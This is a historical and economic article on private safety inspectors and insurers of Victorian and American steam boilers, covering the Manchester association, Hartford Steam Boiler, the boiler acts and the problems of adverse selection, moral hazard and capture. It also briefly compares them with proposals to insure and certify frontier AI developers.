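# Industry-founded safety institutions, from steam boiler insurers to the certification of frontier AI

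## Why dangerous technologies needed outside inspectors

Industry-founded safety institutions are private organisations that manufacturers, insurers and engineers set up to check dangerous technologies, often where no government inspector had any authority. One of the earliest, an association of steam users in Manchester, dates from 1855. Later examples include the American electrical goods tester Underwriters Laboratories, the German inspection associations now known as TÜV, and the bodies through which nuclear operators and chemical companies police one another. These institutions may write rules, test products, inspect machinery or issue certificates. A safety institution, government office or commercial firm acts as a certifier when it states, for others to rely on, that a machine or a company meets a standard.

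All these bodies grew out of a similar difficulty, and the factory steam boiler shows it in its simplest form.

### A boiler in Bingley

On 9 June 1869 a boiler burst in the Yorkshire town of Bingley, killing 15 people and injuring 33. Edward Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), wrote that the bottom of the boiler was so corroded that it tore open. The safety valve had also been overloaded and the alarm whistle gagged. The ballad collection *Songs from the Age of Steam* identifies the building as a bobbin mill, so this is almost certainly the explosion that a witness described to a parliamentary committee the following year. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980), quotes the witness's evidence that the factory stood beside a school and that its fall buried 25 children in the playground, killing eight.

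Boilers could do this because the water inside them was far hotter than its ordinary boiling point. Once the iron split and the pressure fell, part of the water flashed into steam and kept tearing the vessel apart. Marten reckoned that each cubic foot of water in a boiler at 60 pounds per square inch had the explosive effect of a pound of gunpowder, and a boiler of Bingley's size held a few hundred cubic feet.

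The owner of such a boiler often could not judge its condition. Builders set boilers in brickwork, and the corrosion that Marten feared most ate into the iron where damp brick touched it, out of sight. After an explosion at Accrington the same year, he found the torn edges as sharp as a knife, in a boiler whose flues were too narrow for anyone to enter. Owners who had their engines overhauled regularly left their boilers unexamined for years, because they believed a good one could explode only if it ran short of water. They relied on the man who minded the boiler for everything else. Bartrip records that one factory inspector doubted whether one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at, and knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers above him. American boilers were no better looked after. Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler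 Inspection and Insurance Company* (1871) includes a letter from an inspector who found eight inches of hardened sediment in a boiler that the engineer claimed to have cleaned three days earlier.

Workers and neighbours knew even less. According to the local history site Calderdale Companion's *Explosion at Lilly Lane Mill, Halifax [1850]*, one of the girls at a Halifax mill went to the boiler house in November 1850 to ask whether it was safe to carry on. She was told that it was, and the boiler exploded as she walked back. An insurer had money at stake but could judge no better from outside the brickwork, where a sound boiler and a rotten one of the same make looked alike.

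### The economics of a hidden fault

Economists call part of this problem information asymmetry, which means that one side of a bargain knows more than the other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains that year's economics prize, gives the example of insurance clients who know their own accident risk better than the insurer does. Similarly, a mill owner knew his boiler's age, how often he had patched it and how hard he drove it, while the insurer and the weavers upstairs did not. But the theory fits boilers imperfectly, because the owner might not know about the corrosion either. An inspector could therefore sell information to the owner as well as to outsiders.

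Adverse selection is the tendency of an insurance pool or voluntary scheme to attract the worst risks when outsiders cannot tell good risks from bad. Suppose an insurer covers ten boilers for £1,000 each. Eight are sound, with one chance in a thousand of bursting in a year, and two are corroded, with one chance in fifty. The expected annual loss is £1 on a sound boiler and £20 on a corroded one. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone the average, £4.80, and owners who know their boilers are sound may go without insurance. If they all leave, the premium has to rise to £20. Akerlof worked out this argument for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970).

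In Britain, by contrast, the safer boilers seem to have been the ones inspected. A witness told the 1870 committee that the firms paying for inspection or insurance were the careful ones, which kept their plant in good order anyway. If so, the dangerous boilers stayed outside the scheme. A low explosion rate among inspected boilers would also be weaker evidence that inspection worked, because those boilers would have been safer than others even without it.

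People have less incentive to take care when someone else will pay for the loss, a problem called moral hazard. The Manchester association at first refused to sell insurance for this reason. Its committee wrote that cover would "induce a carelessness which the committee think should be punished rather than rewarded". The association competed with insurance companies, so it was not a neutral judge, but the worry was reasonable. How much harm moral hazard does depends on what the insurer can see. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) used a mathematical model of accidents to show that insured owners take proper care if the insurer can observe their precautions and tie the premium to them, and generally take too little if it cannot. Equipment is easier to check than behaviour. An insurer could confirm that a boiler had a safety valve, but not whether the stoker put a brick on it the next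 morning to raise the pressure, which Bartrip says was not unusual. Insurers have other tools too, such as leaving part of each loss with the owner and refusing claims from those who break the policy's terms.

An owner is judgment-proof if he cannot pay in full for the harm he might cause. The part he cannot pay does not deter him. In Shavell's example, somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. The level of care that is best for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, where *x* is what the owner spends on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an explosion at that level of care, and *L* is the harm. A judgment-proof owner who is liable for any harm he causes, and who cares only about his average gain or loss, minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, where *y* is his wealth. Since *y* is smaller than *L*, he spends too little. If a burst boiler would do £5,000 of harm and its owner has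 £1,000, a £30 repair that lowers the chance of explosion by one percentage point prevents £50 of expected harm but saves the owner only £10, so he does not make the repair.

Such an owner also has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for damages that he would never have had to pay himself. Making insurance compulsory avoids this problem, but the same condition applies as before. Compulsory cover tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to weaken care if they cannot (Shavell, 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*).

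Victorian mill owners could escape paying victims even when they had the money. A boiler-maker summed up the law for the parliamentary committee: "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". An injured worker's claim usually failed if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Bereaved families could sue under a separate act, but an engineer told the committee in 1871 that he knew of no case brought under it against a steam user. Criminal law did little more to hold owners responsible. After the Halifax explosion, the owner and a boiler worker were tried for manslaughter. Calderdale Trades Union Council's *He Who Weeps* (2026) records that both went free, after the owner's counsel pointed out that his client had lost property and a niece.

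Only an honest inspector could help with these problems. A certifier or regulator is captured when it serves those it ought to check, as when a boiler inspector passes thin plates because the mill owners do not want to stop their engines. Carpenter and Moss, two Harvard scholars, use a stricter test for government regulation. The rules or their application must turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's "consistently or repeatedly", and "by the intent and action of the industry itself", as quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. Under that test, neither a single bad certificate nor incompetence counts as capture. Carpenter admits in the online magazine ProMarket that scholars have agreed on no reliable warning signs, and that "the public interest" is hard to define.

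Capture destroys the information in the certificate. The Academy credits the economist Michael Spence with showing that a signal can separate good from bad only if sending it costs the bad sufficiently more. A boiler certificate meets that condition as long as the owner of a corroded boiler has to pay for new plates to get one. If he can get it for the usual fee alone, the weavers can't use it to judge whether the boiler is safe.

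### Four different jobs

People use "inspection" and "certification" for quite different kinds of work. One organisation may do several of the jobs below, and each job leaves a gap.

| Job | At the boiler | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a standard | Setting the plate thickness, stays and valves that a given pressure requires | Whether makers and owners follow the rules |
| Testing a design | Trying a new model above its working pressure | What years of heat and damp will do to it |
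| Inspecting a unit in use | Emptying the boiler, entering the flues and examining the iron | What the stoker does once the inspector has left |
| Paying for losses | Compensating the owner or the victims after an explosion | Whether anyone looked at the boiler beforehand |

Writing a standard does not give an organization the power to enforce it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that private bodies draft America's fire and building codes, which have no legal force until states and towns adopt them.

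Testing and inspecting are the easiest jobs to confuse. In Marten's day many engineers trusted the hydraulic test, which meant filling a boiler with water and pumping it above its working pressure. Marten thought the test was an excellent check on a new boiler's workmanship but a poor guide to an old boiler's condition, because old boilers known to be dangerously corroded had withstood double their working pressure without apparent damage. A locomotive boiler with a deep furrow along its seams burst at Manchester in January 1869, though it worked at 130 pounds and had recently passed a test at 180.

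Marten's classification of 219 British explosions over about four years gives some idea of how much each job could achieve. Faults of construction or repair caused 95. Better standards and tests might have reduced that number, although some of these explosions came from bad patching of old boilers. Another 62 came from faults that only periodic examination would find, and 54 from faults that a careful attendant should have prevented. The other 8 had uncertain or outside causes. Marten believed that regular examination would have caught nearly all the faults in the three main groups. That looks generous given the 54 cases of careless attendance, and he was chief engineer of a company that sold such examinations.

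Even inspectors missed some cracks. American Machinist reported that an insured boiler in Rochester exploded while the insurer's inspector was in the room talking with the boiler tender. The fracture lay along a joint under the brickwork, and the insurer's spokesman, who had an interest in saying so, thought that no inspection short of cutting the boiler to pieces would have helped.

### Who pays the inspector

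In client-paid certification, the party under inspection pays the inspector. The Manchester association began in roughly this way. Its members paid an annual fee for each boiler and received a report, and the association lost nothing if an inspected boiler burst. This arrangement tempts the inspector to be agreeable, because a thorough examination means stopping the boiler and losing output, and a client who dislikes the findings can take his fee elsewhere. The danger is modest for private advice, since an owner who pays to learn the state of his own property generally wants the truth, but it grows once he needs a certificate to show to somebody else.

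An insurer that funds inspections from its premiums is a loss-bearing certifier, meaning that it pays if something it approved causes harm. It therefore has its own reason to find corrosion, but that reason is weaker when the policy is small. British steam users often took out nominal cover of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, and with so little at stake the insurer sometimes did not bother to inspect. Insurers also had to keep their customers. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company told the 1870 committee that most clients were reluctant to shut down for the periodic examination, so his company had to either drop the policy or inspect only the outside of the boiler. The company's chairman added that it had no power to condemn a boiler and could only refuse to renew the insurance. He knew of rejected boilers that had stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results.

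The state can pay, and it can compel where private inspectors could only advise. But it bears no loss if its inspector is careless, and it may not want the job. In the 1860s the Home Office and the Board of Trade each argued that boiler explosions were the other's responsibility. Contemporaries most often objected that an owner might stop taking care once an official had approved his boiler. The *Bradford Observer* wrote in 1879 that compulsory government inspection "would take the responsibility off everybody". Many who made this objection had a business to protect, and it could also be made against private inspection. Sir William Fairbairn, the engineer who founded the Manchester association, insisted in 1870 that if a boiler burst after a proper inspection, neither its user nor the inspecting body was to blame.

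### The same problem with frontier AI

The same argument has resumed over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. CSIS reports that insurers cannot see which models their clients run, how the clients govern them, or whether the safety controls they describe exist. There is also no agreed AI standard equivalent to a minimum plate thickness for boilers. Reformers now propose insurance mandates and government-licensed private verifiers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, sees considerable room for insurers to reduce harm in this industry but doubts that they will unless governments intervene.

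How far the older experience supports such plans depends on why some of these bodies were credible while others served whoever paid them or could not make anyone listen, and on whether they helped the technology to spread. CSIS calls insurance an "accelerator" of every transformative technology since steam. Yet of at least 100,000 British boilers at work in 1870, fewer than 20,000 had an independent inspector, by Hiller's estimate.

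## The Manchester boiler inspectors and their insurance rivals

Boiler explosions killed 486 people in Britain in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s, according to official figures that Bartrip reproduces. Better record-keeping and the spread of steam power account for part of the rise, but deaths grew faster than the horsepower of the country's stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869. Eighteenth-century boilers seldom ran above 10 pounds per square inch, and many later ones ran at more than 30. From 1863 to 1868, by the Manchester association's count, boilers killed 390 people while railway accidents killed 244 passengers.

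No official was responsible for preventing boiler explosions. Parliament had given factory inspectors power over the fencing of textile machinery but none over boilers. After a fatal explosion at Johnstone in 1851, one inspector called it an occurrence "to which the Inspector's authority does not reach". Only a coroner could investigate, and only if somebody had died. Coroners often had no money to pay an engineer, and when the Barnstaple coroner asked for one at the Treasury's expense in 1870, the Home Office refused. Jurors who knew nothing about boilers nearly always returned a verdict of accidental death. Sir William Fairbairn complained that owners often took this verdict "as a licence for a repetition of neglect".

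### Thirty shillings a boiler

Fairbairn manufactured boilers, and in 1844 he patented a design with two internal fire tubes, later called the Lancashire boiler. Coroners and magistrates in the northern mill towns regularly called him as a witness after explosions. According to William Pole's Victorian biography, reproduced on the website Electric Scotland, at an inquest in 1851 he wanted an association "either under the local authorities or under Government". But two years later, after an explosion had killed seven people at Blackburn, he thought that manufacturers would much prefer to control their own boilers.

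He spent 1854 canvassing them. The organisers sent 635 invitations and enrolled 271 steam users, and on 23 January 1855 they formally established the Association for the Prevention of Steam Boiler Explosions, later the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Fairbairn said its main purpose was safety, but that it would also remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Bartrip doubts that government inspection was close. The Lancashire mill owners had been quarrelling with the factory inspectors over other safety rules and probably exaggerated the threat.

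Any firm within 35 miles of Manchester could join the association for £2, plus 30 shillings a year for each boiler. Inspectors called regularly, and the chief inspector would come on request for an extra charge. After each visit the inspector wrote a report, filed one copy and sent the other to the owner, who could do as he liked with it. Under the rules, inspectors were to advise members but not take over any responsibility that belonged to them or their staff. The association also helped members burn less coal, which gave them a reason to join besides safety.

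Even so, Fairbairn admitted in 1870 that "only a fraction" of Manchester's boiler users had enrolled. Some stayed away because the association offered no insurance.

### The quarrel over insurance

The Steam Boiler Assurance Company, founded in Manchester in 1859, sold inspection and insurance together. Its customers were steam users who saw little value in an inspector who lost nothing if he was wrong. The committee of the Manchester Steam Users Association replied that insurance encouraged carelessness. The Grace's Guide entry *Manchester Steam Users Association* records that Robert Longridge, the association's first chief inspector, left in 1858, and by 1871 he was writing the annual report of an insurance company.

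More rivals followed. In April 1862 a boiler explosion at the Millfields ironworks in Staffordshire killed 28 people, and local promoters met that month to set up the Midland Steam Boiler Inspection and Assurance Company. *Edward Bindon Marten* (Jordan, 2022) describes how the company appointed Marten, the compiler of the explosion records, as its engineer and let him refuse to insure any boiler he thought unsafe. The company covered 1,119 boilers after about a year. The Manchester association covered 2,689 nearly twenty years after its founding.

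By 1864 the association had lost so much business to the insurers that it began to accept financial liability if a boiler it had inspected exploded, which Bartrip calls insurance in all but name. Ten years later this guarantee was £300 a boiler and covered damage to the boiler and the property around it, except by fire. The association said the guarantee was meant less to compensate members than to prove its own good faith. It still had no shareholders, and an unpaid committee of steam users ran it.

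The guarantee made the association a loss-bearing certifier on a small scale. Its income in 1874 was £5,236, and each failure could cost it nearly 6 per cent of that, which gave it a meaningful incentive to look for corrosion. But the guarantee was small compared with the harm a boiler explosion could do, and it covered property, not deaths or injuries. The Millfields explosion caused at least £2,000 of damage to the ironworks alone.

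The insurance companies did not fill that gap. For much of the century, public liability insurance, which pays for harm to outsiders, was considered against public policy. The nominal policies that many owners bought gave insurers little reason to inspect. In 1879 the *Bradford Observer* suggested that an insurer who had neglected an inspection should have to pay "for the real damage and compensation". If Parliament had adopted the idea, insurers would have had a much stronger reason to open up the flues.

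By the mid-1860s the Manchester inspectors and their insurance rivals were selling much the same service, an inspection backed by at most a few hundred pounds, and neither could force an owner to stop using a dangerous boiler.

The owner also decided which of his boilers an inspector saw. The Britannia ironworks at Bradley, in the Black Country, had six boilers, and Marten's company inspected and insured some of them. In December 1869 one of the others exploded and killed eight men. Marten told the inquest that he would have condemned it on sight. The corrosion was inside, clear of the brickwork, where anyone walking round the bottom of the boiler would have seen it. The jury blamed the boiler's age and worn condition and censured nobody.

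### Why inspection stayed voluntary

Fairbairn tried to turn the prospect of state intervention into business for the association. In 1864 he proposed that the government investigate every explosion, and he offered to have the association carry out inspections in return for an annual grant and a fee for each visit. The Home Office showed some interest but did not pursue the proposal. In 1866 it sent a civil engineer, Robert Rawlinson, to report on a textile mill that had collapsed after a boiler explosion. Rawlinson recommended that private bodies carry out compulsory inspections under general government supervision, with their certificates open to the factory inspector, and that stokers be certified too. Officials found his recommendations "practical and valuable" but did not act on them.

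The private inspectors fought the next proposal, an 1869 bill from three MPs for a national register of boilers and an inspector-general to oversee them. The Manchester association petitioned the Home Office against it, and board members of the Boiler Insurance and Steam Power Company travelled to London to lobby MPs. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company wrote to the president of the Board of Trade that government inspection would be expensive, inconvenience owners and hold back improvements in boilers. He thought the government might instead recommend the services of companies like his, and warn owners that they would be liable for injuries if they did not use them. Probably because of this pressure, the MPs withdrew their bill in August without a debate.

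A select committee of the House of Commons took up the question in 1870 and reported in 1871. Its chairman, John Hick, also sat on the committee of the Manchester association. The select committee eventually had nineteen members. Nine represented Lancashire constituencies, at least eleven came from manufacturing or commerce, and four were cotton spinners. Most of the evidence came from engineers, boiler-makers and people connected with the inspection and insurance companies. No trade union official testified. Witnesses proposed five schemes, and the committee rejected the four that would have made inspection compulsory. It thought the explosions that inspection could prevent were too rare to justify compulsion, and it feared that compulsion would make owners feel less responsible for their boilers.

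This looks a good deal like capture, and Bartrip points out that the recommendations suited the private inspectors and would have brought them more business. But the committee also wanted to make the owner of a burst boiler prove that the cause was beyond his control, and to end the employers' defence that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Four cotton spinners had little to gain from either change. The report more clearly suited the inspection companies than the mill owners. Not everyone in the inspection trade argued for leaving owners alone, since Marten told the committee that there should be a power to stop a dangerous boiler. Parliament did not act on the report, and bills based on it failed in 1871 and 1872.

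Bartrip concludes that the Manchester association's inspections almost certainly delayed government intervention. Intervention was also delayed because neither the Home Office nor the Board of Trade wanted the work. As late as 1879, a Board of Trade official wrote that the state should not regulate how "trading concerns like these associations" did business. There is also no sign of trade union interest before the mid-1870s. When the unions did take up the subject, they mainly demanded certificates of competence for the men who minded boilers. They suspected that employers opposed this because qualified men would cost more, and that insurers opposed it because they would sell fewer policies.

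### The act of 1882

The association petitioned the Home Secretary for legislation in 1876. According to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*, it later drafted the Boiler Explosion Bill that reached the Commons in 1881. Hugh Mason, a cotton-mill owner and MP who had succeeded Fairbairn as the association's president, reintroduced the bill in 1882.

In the parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, Mason described a recent explosion at Batley that had killed 16 people. The owner had bought the boiler second-hand, worked it for 25 years and put a large stone on the safety valve to raise the pressure. A coroner's jury called the explosion an accident. After MPs protested, the Home Secretary ordered a technical inquiry, and a court then convicted the owner of manslaughter and sent him to prison for 12 months. Mason's bill would provide a proper inquiry after every explosion,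 whether or not anyone had died.

The *Boiler Explosions Act 1882*, published in the Irish Statute Book, became law in July of that year. Owners or users had to report an explosion to the Board of Trade within 24 hours or risk a fine of up to £20. The Board could send an independent engineer to make a preliminary inquiry. It could also order a formal investigation in open court, before at least one engineer and one lawyer, and had to make the findings public. The court could charge the costs to anyone it had summoned. The report form also included a question about who had last inspected or insured the boiler, so the Board would learn of a certifier's failures as well as an owner's.

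The act did not require anyone to have a boiler inspected or to be qualified to run one. An MP named Aylmer moved a clause that would have required a Board of Trade certificate for everyone in charge of a boiler, but the House rejected it. Another, Mac Iver, said that the bill would not be "a bit of use" unless it gave owners a reason to submit to inspection. Joseph Chamberlain, speaking for the government, thought that inquiries into railway accidents and shipwrecks had already shown how much publicity could do. The Board of Trade seems to have used its new powers gently. In 1889 an MP put the tally at 336 preliminary inquiries and one formal investigation, and asked whether it was true that nobody had ever been made to pay the costs. An act of 1890 extended the system to ships and mines.

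### Why fewer people died

By the time Parliament acted, the worst years were over. The annual averages below come from Bartrip's figures.

| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840s | 10.4 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| 1850s | 24.8 | 48.6 | 2.0 |
| 1860s | 48.3 | 71.0 | 1.5 |
| 1878–85 | 40.8 | 41.1 | 1.0 |

Bartrip dates the fall in deaths from about 1870. It may have begun later, because in Marten's count, as Jordan reports it, explosions peaked at 88 in 1873 and deaths at 93 in 1876. A few disasters can also swing the annual totals. The explosions at Batley, Walsall and Glasgow that Mason described to the Commons together killed 66 people.

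Deaths from boiler explosions fell by about two-fifths between the 1860s and 1878–85, but the number of explosions fell by only about a sixth. The number of boilers was growing fast, so the risk per boiler must have fallen further. In the recorded figures, most of the fall in deaths came from fewer deaths per explosion. Fuller reporting of minor accidents could produce the same pattern, especially after the 1882 act required owners to report them.

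Bartrip offers several explanations and does not choose between them. Boilers were certainly better built. From the 1850s makers braced the flat ends with stay bolts and gusset plates. Around 1866 they began to flange the end plates instead of joining them with angle iron, and in the 1870s they adopted drilling and machine riveting. Bartrip thinks the most important change may have been mild steel, which has a greater tensile strength than wrought iron and began to replace it in 1865. Marten knew of boilers that had worked for thirty or even fifty years, so new materials would have taken a long time to reach most boiler houses, which fits a slow improvement over the last third of the century.

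Private inspection alone cannot explain so much. Hiller estimated that it reached less than a fifth of British boilers in 1870. If those boilers were of average risk, preventing every explosion among them would have cut the national total by less than a fifth, and much of that benefit would already have shown up in the 1860s figures. Inspection could account for the later fall only if many more owners signed up afterwards, and it is unclear how many did.

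Bartrip also mentions better medical care, which would have turned some deaths into injuries and so fits the drop in deaths per explosion. Managers and workers may also have become more careful. The Employers' Liability Act made it easier for injured workers to claim compensation, but it dates only from 1880, so it cannot have started the decline.

The association had a good record with its own boilers, though the evidence is thinner than its supporters suggested. Mason, who was not a disinterested witness, told the Commons that no employee of a member had ever died in a boiler explosion. He guessed that the country had 100,000 stationary boilers, of which the association's 2,689 would make up 2.7 per cent. With 40 or 50 explosions a year nationally, that many boilers of ordinary risk would have a little over one explosion a year, and perhaps a dozen deaths in a decade. A record of no deaths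 would be much better than that. If there were really 200,000 boilers, the upper estimate given to the select committee, the expected numbers would halve. The members were also probably careful firms to begin with.

In 1896 the association reported that only one of the 44 explosions it had recorded in the past year involved a member's boiler. That is 2.3 per cent, not far below the association's likely share of the country's boilers in the 1870s. Without knowing its share in 1896, we cannot tell from this figure whether members' boilers were safer than the rest.

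Inspectors may have done more good through what they learned than through the boilers they visited. Fairbairn had wanted the association to do research as well, but his colleagues removed this from the programme, so he did it with support from the Royal Society and the British Association. In 1858 he reported experiments in which he crushed iron tubes under water pressure. They showed that a fire tube grew markedly weaker as it grew longer. He recommended fitting stiff iron rings round the tube; two rings on a 24-foot tube made it behave like three 8-foot ones. Of the 649 explosions whose cause Marten could identify by 1866, including those on ships and locomotives, 119 were caused by collapsed tubes. Marten noted that many boilers still lacked the rings, but where makers did fit them, they protected workers even in mills that no inspector had entered. The association itself investigated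 more than 1,000 explosions, by Mason's account, and published its findings. Better construction and private inspection were therefore not wholly separate causes of safer boilers.

Bartrip concludes that private inspection was "never effective in controlling explosions", because owners did not have to let inspectors in. He does not blame the inspectors, whose safety records he considers good.

### Compulsory examination at last

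That changed with the Factory and Workshop Act 1901, which came into force on 1 January 1902. *The Law Relating to Factories and Workshops* (1901), by the barrister William Bowstead, lists the Act's steam boiler rules among the new provisions. Every boiler that raised steam in a factory or workshop needed a safety valve, a steam gauge and a water gauge, and a "competent person" had to examine it thoroughly at least once every 14 months. The signed report had to go into the factory's register within 14 days. If the examiner worked for an inspection company or association, its chief engineer had to sign as well. The rules did not apply to railway companies' locomotives or to the Crown's boilers.

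The act made examination by a competent person compulsory, but it created no corps of government boiler inspectors, and factories could still choose their own examiner. A company like Hiller's could supply the competent person, much as Rawlinson had proposed 35 years earlier. The act also gave magistrates the power to forbid the use of a dangerous boiler, which no insurer had ever had. The *Factories Act 1961* still barred factories from using a boiler that had not been examined within the prescribed period.

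The Manchester association survived until 1932, when it became part of an insurance company.

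## Hartford Steam Boiler and inspection paid for by premiums

In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company combined inspection and insurance from the start. In 1857 several young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed the Polytechnic Club, where they often discussed boiler explosions. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,800 people. The company, whose founders included members of the club, dates its founding to 30 June 1866.

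The company, now called HSB, says on its website that its founders expected inspections to make boilers safer, and expected insurance to give owners a reason to have inspections and to guarantee the quality of those inspections. It adds that the insurance was secondary to safety. A company that sells insurance has an interest in describing its origins this way. HSB also published the book-length history of the company, Weaver and McNulty's *An evolving concern* (1991), and most of the figures on its inspections come from its magazine or its staff.

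Hartford Steam Boiler had no competitors in the American market for 17 years. Frank Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* describes the first, founded in 1883, as having a "brief and somewhat erratic career". Fitch wrote the paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society around Hartford's fiftieth anniversary, by which time thirteen American companies insured boilers.

### From application to claim

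A. D. Risteen, who worked for the company, described its routine in a chapter of Zartman's *Yale Readings in Insurance* (1909). A mill owner with a single boiler would typically buy $5,000 of cover for three years. The premium for the whole term was 1 per cent, or $50. An agent filled in a form, the owner signed it, and the company sent an inspector.

The owner had to have the boiler cold and ready. The inspector crawled inside, measured the plates and the spacing of the rivets, and then examined the outside. His form had 42 main questions, and sub-questions might bring the total to 75. If the boiler was too small to enter, he looked in through the hand-holes and gave it a hydraulic test. A chief inspector then calculated the highest pressure the company would allow, and sometimes spotted a weakness that the first inspector had missed.

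If the inspector found a badly corroded plate, the company told the owner what repairs it wanted and held the application until the inspector had come back to check them. If the boiler was past repair, he condemned it. Fire insurers charged more for a dangerous building, but Risteen insisted that "there is no rate at which a boiler is insurable" once anyone had reason to doubt its safety. Examining every boiler before insuring it also largely protected the company from adverse selection.

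The inspector earned the same whether he passed a boiler or failed it. But the company disapproved of "wholesale condemnation", and he had to justify each refusal to his superiors with reasons that would also satisfy the owner.

The policy covered damage to the owner's and his neighbours' property, as well as deaths and injuries, which the Manchester association's guarantee left out. The company usually limited its payment for any one death to $5,000. This was also the limit of a typical single-boiler policy, so one death could use up the cover. By the early 1940s, injury cover was an optional extra in the standard American policy and excluded claims under workers' compensation laws, according to Seymour Smith's actuarial paper *Boiler and Machinery Insurance*.

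After issuing the policy, the company usually inspected the boiler four times a year. It arranged one full examination in advance. For the other three visits, the inspector came unannounced while the boiler was running, tested the safety valve and gauges, and checked the pressure. These visits gave the company some idea of how the stoker worked when he wasn't expecting anyone. At one Massachusetts cotton mill, an inspector found the boiler room empty and heard steam escaping. He drew the fire and had almost finished shutting off the boiler when the attendant returned. A brick arch had fallen in, the flames had overheated the back plate, and the rivets of its braces had pulled through. Risteen thought the plate would probably have blown out within minutes.

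The owner received a written report after each full examination. In October 1907, Hartford Steam Boiler (1907) told the city of Fort Worth, Texas, that two of its boilers had no scale, corrosion or leaks. Other owners got a list of faults, and the inspector classed each one as trivial, bordering on dangerous, or immediately dangerous.

The company could not force anyone to make repairs, but it could cancel the policy and refund part of the premium. By Smith's time, its representative could also suspend the cover on the spot by written notice. Smith thought this let the insurer stop a dangerous boiler at once, though the owner could still run it uninsured. Risteen believed few owners would take the risk. If the boiler burst after they had ignored a warning, they would have no insurance and would probably face heavy damages for negligence. The threat would have meant less to a Victorian mill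 owner in Lancashire, because injured workers could seldom sue him successfully.

If an insured boiler exploded, the company sent an adjuster. He and the owner agreed on the amount of the loss or brought in an arbitrator. He also searched the wreckage for the cause, so the company could warn its other customers about the same fault.

### What the inspectors found

The company's report for February 1869, which Scientific American printed that April as *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, covers 332 boilers. Inspectors examined only 84 of them internally. They found 226 defects, called 26 dangerous, and condemned four boilers. One inspector tapped a corroded plate with his hammer and knocked a hole through it. The company noted that it had found many similar cases in places where the law already required an annual inspection. The law required state and city inspectors to apply only the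 hydraulic test, which could miss such faults.

Forty years later the company employed more than 200 inspectors. In 1908 they made 124,990 full examinations, or around 600 each. That is about two every working day, not counting the unannounced visits. Inspectors could often examine several boilers on one trip to a large plant, but the workload was still heavy because they had to answer up to 75 questions about a new boiler.

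By 1915 Hartford's inspectors were finding 178,992 defects a year, of which they considered 22,077 dangerous. Fitch reproduced the full list from the company's magazine. Scale and sediment made up almost two-fifths of the defects but only 16 per cent of the dangerous ones. The largest group of dangerous defects was faulty tubes and flues, with 6,683 cases. The inspectors also found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

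These totals count faults, most of which would not have caused an explosion. The company also decided for itself which faults were dangerous, and a large total was good advertising. Condemnations are more informative because the company had to refuse business to make them. In February 1869 it condemned about one boiler for every 20 it examined internally. Its magazine, *The Locomotive*, reported 36 unsafe boilers from 3,552 full examinations in November 1889, or about one in 100. In 1908 the company condemned 572, about one in every 220 full examinations. Better boilers could explain the decline, and so could repeat visits, since a growing share of the boilers had already passed at least once. The company may also have become slower to condemn boilers as it faced more competitors, although Risteen's account gives no sign of that.

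### Where the premium went

According to Risteen, about 80 per cent of the company's premium income paid for finding customers and inspecting their boilers, 10 per cent paid for losses, and 10 per cent was profit. The owner with $5,000 of cover paid $16.67 a year, of which only about $1.67 went to losses. Risteen defended the price as an even bet that the boiler would not blow up in 300 years. By the company's own accounts, the odds were about ten times better than that, so the owner was mainly buying inspections, and anyone who wanted only insurance was getting a poor deal.

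Trout calls this the specialization effect of insurance, in which a policyholder pays an expert to help prevent losses because the expert is better at it. The effect is uncontroversial and does not require the insurer to correct anyone's bad incentives. Trout distinguishes it from the net regulatory effect, which is the reduction in harm from an insurer's inspections, rules and prices, minus the harm from the moral hazard its cover creates. Risteen thought moral hazard negligible in boiler insurance, by which he meant that owners did not blow up their own boilers for the insurance money, but an insured owner might still put off a repair.

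Fitch put the cost of inspection alone at about half of premium income. Smith's later figures are close to that. They cover the nationwide business from 1937 to 1941 of shareholder-owned insurers licensed in New York, and separate boilers from other machinery such as turbines and electric motors.

| Share of premium, 1937–41 | Boilers | Other machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 41.3% | 18.1% |
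| Losses | 12.3% | 27.2% |
| Finding customers, including commission | 30.3% | 28.6% |
| Administration, claims handling and taxes | 17.4% | 19.1% |
| Profit and contingencies | −1.3% | 7.0% |

The same companies spent more on inspecting boilers and machinery than on inspections for workers' compensation insurance, even though workers' compensation brought in more than twelve times as much in premiums. In 2015, most boiler and machinery insurers still spent more on underwriting and inspection than on losses and claims, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Boiler and Machinery/Equipment Breakdown Insurance* (2015).

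For boiler inspections to pay for themselves through lower claims alone, losses without them would have had to be about 54 per cent of the premium, more than four times the actual 12 per cent. Fitch thought inspection reduced losses considerably, though he gave no figures for this. He wrote that experience showed a "declining loss ratio" where inspection was good, and that cutting inspection spending substantially risked a disproportionate rise in losses.

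Smith's annual figures allow a rough check. Between 1939 and 1941 these insurers cut their spending on boiler inspection by about $235,000, and their boiler losses rose by about $383,000, as Fitch would have predicted. But Smith was expecting higher losses because factories were running around the clock as war production grew, which strained their boilers, and because repairs were becoming more expensive.

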